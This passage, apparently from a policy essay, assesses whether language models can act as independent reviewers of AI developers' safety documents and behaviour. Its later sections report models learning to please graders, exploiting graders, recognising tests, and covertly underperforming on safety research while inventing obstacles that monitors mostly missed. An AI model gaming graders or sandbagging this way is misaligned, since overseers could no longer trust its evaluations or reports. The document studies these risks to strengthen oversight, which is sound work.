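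Even the best models barely improved on a program that always answered 2, which would have been off by about 1.1 points, judging by the researchers' published scores. In *AIReg-Bench*, by contrast, always answering 3 would have been about 1.3 points from a typical expert's score, while the ten models were between 0.45 and 0.78 points from the median.

The most likely explanation is the wording of the task. Marino and colleagues gave their models a legal article and asked how likely it was that a system complied with it. Semitsu and colleagues gave theirs only brief labels, such as "partial overlap" and "limited overlap", with no detailed rubric or worked examples. The researchers used similar labels and their scores were mostly within a point of each other, so they may have shared an understanding of "partial" that the models lacked.

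Other differences probably contributed. Semitsu and colleagues worked in Japanese, did not test the leading commercial models, and compared the models with individual people instead of a median. Their two document pairs also produced only 30 scores per person. The study is therefore weak evidence against using AI reviewers for compliance, but it gives good reason not to ask them for a number on a loosely defined scale.

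### Compliance tools for developers

Small companies often can't afford a lawyer for each AI system. Marino and colleagues cite one estimate that an assessment under the AI Act costs €7,500. Many websites now offer a free check instead.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Only two use AI. Both are chatbots, and one mostly follows a script. Eight are questionnaires in which a developer chooses answers that describe its system, and fixed rules turn those answers into a report.

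Tao and colleagues put six invented cases through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The cases ranged from emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits, to an email spam filter, which it barely regulates. Many reports gave a risk level without establishing whether the user provided the system or only used it, although the duties depend on this. The advice often restated the law instead of giving the developer next steps. Coverage was better for classifying risk than for duties such as data governance and cybersecurity. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such tools could create "a false sense of compliance".

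None of the 48 reports came from a language model, so the study doesn't show how well AI reviewers do this job. It shows the method they would replace, a questionnaire that relies on the developer's answers. If a company wrongly says its system doesn't rank job applicants, it will get a reassuring report. A language model that read the product's documentation might find the mistake.

Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, built a tool that works from a longer description, a form with 23 sections in which a developer covers matters such as training data, testing and human oversight. In the published tests, Claude Sonnet 4 compared the developer's answers with the articles of five laws, including the AI Act. A full check took less than two minutes and cost about $3.

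To test PASTA, three lawyers scored 324 pairs, each made up of one section of a form and one article of the AI Act or California's privacy law. They rated how seriously the section conflicted with the article, from 0 to 5, which took each lawyer almost nine hours. The rank correlation between PASTA's scores and the lawyers' median was 0.63, where 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. PASTA was within one point of the lawyers on 94% of pairs.

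The 94% is less impressive than it looks because serious violations were uncommon in the sample, so a tool that reported no violations at all would often have been within a point too. PASTA also tended to underrate serious violations. Yang and colleagues describe these ratings as conservative, but for a regulator they are too lenient on the violations that matter most.

The choice of sections may also have hidden some of PASTA's errors. The lawyers saw only six sections from each of three forms, the ones in which PASTA itself had found the worst violations on average. If PASTA had overlooked a serious problem in one of the other 17 sections, the lawyers would never have seen it. A random sample of sections would have better shown how much PASTA misses.

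PASTA shows a developer its text beside the problems it finds in each section and suggests improvements. This feedback makes it easier to tailor the text to the evaluation. A developer might raise its score just by adding a sentence about human oversight, so a regulator should be wary of accepting a good PASTA report as evidence.

### Scoring developers' public documents

Careful scoring takes a lot of work. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. People did the scoring, and the published method names no AI scorer. One researcher first scored how developers identify, analyse and reduce risks, and another first scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score. The team read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, or about 130 words per score.

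One criterion is whether a framework states the greatest risk the company will accept in each area. The company could express this as a number, such as a number of deaths for biological risks, or describe a scenario. The researchers scored each criterion 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the researchers used a demanding standard, based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The results also predate the new version of Anthropic's framework, released in February 2026.

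Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%) addresses a criterion. They revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores fairer, but it also means they can't show how often two people working alone would agree. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They disclose this, but the US defence programme forbids this kind of overlap.

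An AI reviewer could do the first pass cheaply. Saha and Shukla's system cost about eight cents per control, and at that rate 780 verdicts would cost about $66. The published scores and reasons would be a good test of such a reviewer, and would guide it better than the brief labels in Semitsu and colleagues' study. However, newer models may have seen those scores and reasons in training, so a fairer test would use frameworks that developers published after them.

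Even a perfect reading of a safety framework would not show whether the developer keeps its promises. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. A reviewer who read only the framework would have given xAI credit for the promise.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) automated a simpler kind of scoring, which measured how much developers disclose about their models. For each topic, such as child safety or resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, software searched the web for what the developer had published. Three language models then labelled the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label was used. Scoring 50 AI models cost less than $3.

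Three developers appear near the top of the Atlas's results but score much lower in Stelling and colleagues' assessment.

| Developer | AI Transparency Atlas | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 80% | 34% |
| Microsoft | about 80% | 18% |
| xAI | about 80% | 16% |

The two sets of scores are compatible because the Atlas measures how much developers publish about their models, while Stelling and colleagues measured what the developers' frameworks commit them to do. But Mamirov and colleagues call their percentages "compliance", and a reader could easily take 80% compliance to mean that a company is mostly safe.

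Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, so the Atlas's accuracy is unknown. They argue that developers can't easily inflate their scores because a topic needs substantive detail to earn full marks, and because a developer would have to get high scores from three models instead of one. Requiring detail is a reasonable safeguard, but using three models is a weaker one, since a long and confident section about safety testing could get high scores from all three for the same reason.

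Developers often publish too little about their tests for anyone to check the results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. Of the distinct combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. An AI reviewer that reads a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, can therefore confirm that the developer reports a safety score, but it usually can't tell whether the score is right.

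### Judging behaviour

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by testing the model directly. The AI reviewer then judges the model's actual answers rather than the developer's description of how the model usually answers.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, did this for the four risks that the EU's code prioritises: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They gave 18 models 1,188 items from 19 public tests. The researchers scored only altered versions of the items, because the public tests may have been in the models' training data. Some versions reworded the request, while others placed it in a realistic scenario with documents and earlier messages.

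When a test had no fixed answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each scored the response against that test's rubric. On a random sample, their agreement with two human raters (kappa between 0.78 and 0.82) was about the same as the raters' agreement with each other. Claude refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. This is a practical problem for a regulator, because models may be most likely to refuse to score the responses that most need a verdict.

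Reliable judges also need good test questions. A person who compared a sample of the altered items with the originals found that 83% still tested the same harm. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only each model's worst answer to an item instead of the average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. A regulator would have to decide which score the standard refers to, since a model that usually refuses to help with a weapon but helps after one rewording could pass on its average score and fail on its worst answer.

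Language models also judge well when someone has already broken the standard into small questions. Virgolin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark answers about the AI Act against up to five specific pass-or-fail criteria per question. A person who reviewed 50 of its judgments agreed with all of them. This test was fairly lenient, because the single reviewer checked the model's verdicts instead of scoring the answers separately.

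Agreement was much lower when the standard was a broad statement of principles. Some developers publish a model specification, which sets out how their models should behave. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (October 2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a model had to choose between two legitimate values, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Three AI judges then each decided whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with OpenAI's specification. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only about 0.42.

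The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations. But difficult cases are the most likely to reach a regulator. If a specification requires a model both to respect a user's choices and to prevent harm, one judge can pass an answer on the first principle and another can fail it on the second. A better judge would not resolve the disagreement, because the specification doesn't specify which principle takes priority.

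Zhang and colleagues used such disagreements to find contradictions and ambiguous passages in the specifications. A regulator could do the same with a draft standard by having several models apply it to difficult cases and reviewing the passages on which they disagree. People would then have to decide what those passages should mean, preferably before the standard is enforced.

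## Can an AI reviewer be independent of the AI system it reviews?

A language model that reviews a college has no ties to it, but one that reviews an AI developer may be that developer's own product, or another company's model that was trained on much of the same text as the model under review. The reviewing model may also have helped produce the evidence, for instance by summarising test results. A regulator can't easily avoid these ties, because only a few companies make the strongest models and the regulator has to assess all of those companies.

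### Does a model favour its own developer?

The simplest worry is that a model would go easy on the company that makes it, as Claude might with Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a self-preference test, which checks whether models score work higher when the prompt attributes it to Claude. The newest models added less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, although some earlier ones added more. If scores were spread evenly along the scale, a 0.2-point increase would move only about 2% of cases from fail to pass.

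Anthropic ran the test again for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, and concluded that favouritism was not a large influence on its scores. This is consistent with Żatuchin's analysis, which found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. But Anthropic was testing its own models, so a regulator should repeat the test on its own material. It could replace "Anthropic" with another developer's name in a copy of a safety framework and see whether the verdicts change.

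A model can also criticise the company that made it. Before Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models in August 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude noted its conflict of interest and called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful. It also wrote that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

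No human outsider could search that much internal material in 24 minutes, which counts in favour of AI reviewers. But the review was closer to an internal audit than to an accreditor's review, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, asked the question and decided what to do with the answer. The incident stayed redacted. Anthropic said that the first two criticisms deserved a fuller response, but that it had no time to give one before publication.

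Models can even be useful judges of their own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for signs of misuse right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. However, Claude was mostly looking for misconduct by users, which is easier to judge impartially than its own. The comparison also can't reveal harmful conversations that both Claude and the classifier missed.

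### Blind spots that the reviewer and the model share

An impartial reviewer can still make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. Suppose a developer's models never learned from their training data that a certain kind of medical advice is dangerous. The newest model gives the advice, and an older model from the same family, acting as the reviewer, doesn't flag it. An AI reviewer is much less likely to share a mistake like this with a college it reviews.

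Anthropic relied heavily on related models to assess Claude Opus 4.8. The previous version, Opus 4.7, summarised the new model's training transcripts so that staff could look for worrying behaviour, and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic also ran about 2,600 automated test sessions in which Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 probed the new model. Because these models are so closely related, agreement among them may show only that they reason in similar ways.

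Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that some scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, but cited the self-preference test as reassurance. The test doesn't answer the objection, because a judge that ignores labels can still share the assessed model's errors. Two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs, also tested Opus 4.8, which is a better reply to the objection. But they covered fewer scenarios, so most of the automated assessment still came from Claude models.

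An invented example shows how much shared blind spots can matter. Suppose that a fifth of a model's failures come from a blind spot it shares with its whole family. A reviewer from that family misses all of these and 10% of the rest, so its false-pass rate is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, or 28%.

Adding a second reviewer from the same family, with otherwise independent errors, reduces this only to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8%. If the second reviewer instead came from a different family, lacked the blind spot and missed 10% of all failures, only 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 2.8% of failures would get past both. In practice, models from different developers learn from similar text and share some blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller.

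AI reviewers can also determine which evidence people see. Anthropic disclosed in the same August report that its filters against biological weapons had not run for eleven months on its platforms for outside contractors, who generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, most from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 that remained and 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

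Using a model was the only practical way to search so much text, but the reassuring result depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous conversations. Reading a few hundred unflagged transcripts would hardly help, because real misuse would be so rare. Anthropic could learn more by mixing invented dangerous conversations into the real transcripts and counting how many the model flags.

### Models that learn what a grader wants

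In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader that assigns the scores can be another language model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether such training teaches a model to please its grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

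If a developer trains its model with a grader that resembles the regulator's AI reviewer, the model may learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of the standard. This would have the same effect as tailoring, even if nobody intended it. Safety training might reduce the tendency, but the experiment did not test that.

Anthropic found signs of something similar in Opus 4.8. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the episodes it sampled, and in about 0.5% the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. The method was preliminary, and Anthropic considered some of these cases benign. Still, an AI reviewer that had only the model's written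 reasoning would probably have missed most of them.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, much as American hospitals had slightly fewer deaths while surveyors were visiting. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could distinguish tests from real use with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. This ability makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests. A regulator could compare test results with records of ordinary use, but only the developer has those records.

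### Reviewers that quietly do worse work

An AI reviewer might also do its job badly without admitting it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did this on some safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

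The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It could arguably have been right to openly refuse some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Neither OpenAI nor Højmark and colleagues tested document review. Checking whether a safety framework names a responsible executive seems less likely to make a model refuse or withhold effort than teaching another model to evade monitors. The danger is probably greatest when the reviewer handles material about weapons or deception, where Claude refused to score some responses in Emmerson and colleagues' study. A regulator can give an item to someone else if the reviewer openly refuses it, but can't tell from the result alone that a reviewer has skimmed the evidence and wrongly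 returned "met".

A regulator could adapt OpenAI's method by giving the reviewer the same file twice, once as a safety assessment and once as an ordinary editing job, and comparing how many problems it finds each time. The regulator would not need to know why the model was underperforming.

### What readers of Anthropic's public report could not know

Even an impartial reviewer can judge only the evidence it receives. A dispute about the pace of Anthropic's research shows how much a public document can leave out. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises in two parts. For the threshold to be met, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

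In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An AI reviewer would reasonably have concluded from this that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

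METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the private version and other internal data. It calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. But METR judged that the report understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

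The public wording was equally consistent with a factor of 1.97 and a factor of 1.3, so even a careful reader could not have told which was correct. The public report included results for an unreleased model, Model 2, but METR's later assessment added scores for more recent internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results of the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with progress otherwise at its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

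METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal benchmark scores, data about training and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was due to AI. METR's main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the team was not unanimous. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this statement on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

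Outside reviewers with less access had less evidence. On 1 September METR (2026) published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with a few of METR's own tests. Three weeks later Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that external testing was consistent with this. That may have been a fair reading of the evidence available in September, since METR's longer assessment did not end until late October.

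Access can also reveal that a correct conclusion has poor support. In its previous risk report, from February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, partly because a staff survey was small and had coarse questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A good AI reviewer might have criticised the survey from the text alone, but it would probably have needed the individual answers to find the miscount.

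These cases don't show that people are better reviewers than language models. METR itself used AI, mostly to analyse data. An AI reviewer with the private report could have noticed the difference between the two versions in seconds, and Claude's review of another section suggests it might have objected.

### How much access should auditors have?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

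| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for developers of leading models |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
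| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An AI reviewer given only a system card and a safety framework would fall at the bottom of this scale or below it, however well it read them. Depending on the level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to examine the inside of models, training processes, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions. Auditors would state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse if, for example, the developer changed the model. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they stand to benefit from demand for such audits, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

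Cost is one objection. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. That is about half a year of work for one person, to answer one main question about one company. A large developer could easily afford this. The more likely shortage is of people with the right expertise and no ties to the industry, and Brundage and colleagues themselves list the supply of competent auditors as an urgent problem.

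Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing research methods could worsen the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment, in METR's words, "much more than would be ideal". METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence and to describe some of what was missing.

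Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a sensible precedent because it lets an outsider object to redactions that protect the company's reputation more than its secrets. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a redacted version.

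They also suggest having AI summarise information that is too sensitive for auditors to see. This could reduce the conflict between access and secrecy, but if the developer's own model writes the summary, the auditors are again relying on the developer's account. The auditors should choose the model themselves, run it on computers that the developer can't alter, and test it by planting facts in the records and checking that the summary reports them.

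### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with every threat to independence. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each would help.

| Problem | Reviewers from several developers | Planted defects | Human experts with access | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Much | Much | Much | Some |
| Shared blind spots | Some | Only for defects that people think of | Much | Some |
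| A model that behaves better for graders | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| A reviewer that quietly does worse work | Some | Much, unless it recognises the test | Much | Some |
| Evidence missing from the documents | None | None | Much | Little |

Access should come first because none of the others can supply missing evidence. Three models from three companies would all have read "not yet by a factor of 2" and reached the same verdict.

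A regulator can easily use reviewers from several developers when the documents are public, but secret documents make this harder. Anthropic would understandably object if the regulator sent Anthropic's research plans to a model that OpenAI runs. Running an open-weight model on the regulator's own computers would avoid this, though the model might be a weaker reviewer.

A regulator can estimate its reviewer's false-pass rate by planting defects, but people usually plant the faults they already know about. In the invented example above, this test would give a rate of 10% when the true rate was 28%. The regulator should therefore also test the reviewer on real failures that were discovered later, especially ones that earlier models from the same family missed.

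Publishing a reviewer's reasons lets outsiders find bad arguments, such as the Ontario reviewer's appeal to "standard practice" when the minutes had little detail. But a model's stated reasons can change between runs, and redactions may remove the important ones. Publication also shows developers in detail what the reviewer rewards, and the published reasons may end up in the training data of their next models. A regulator can publish the reasons and still keep its planted defects and some of its test questions secret.

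Human experts have ties to developers too. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their METR review, although it made no redactions. They were more independent than Claude, which reviewed the same section, but they had only the internal report, while Claude had internal messages, documents and code. A regulator with legal powers could demand both independence and better access, and would not need the developer's permission to publish its conclusion.
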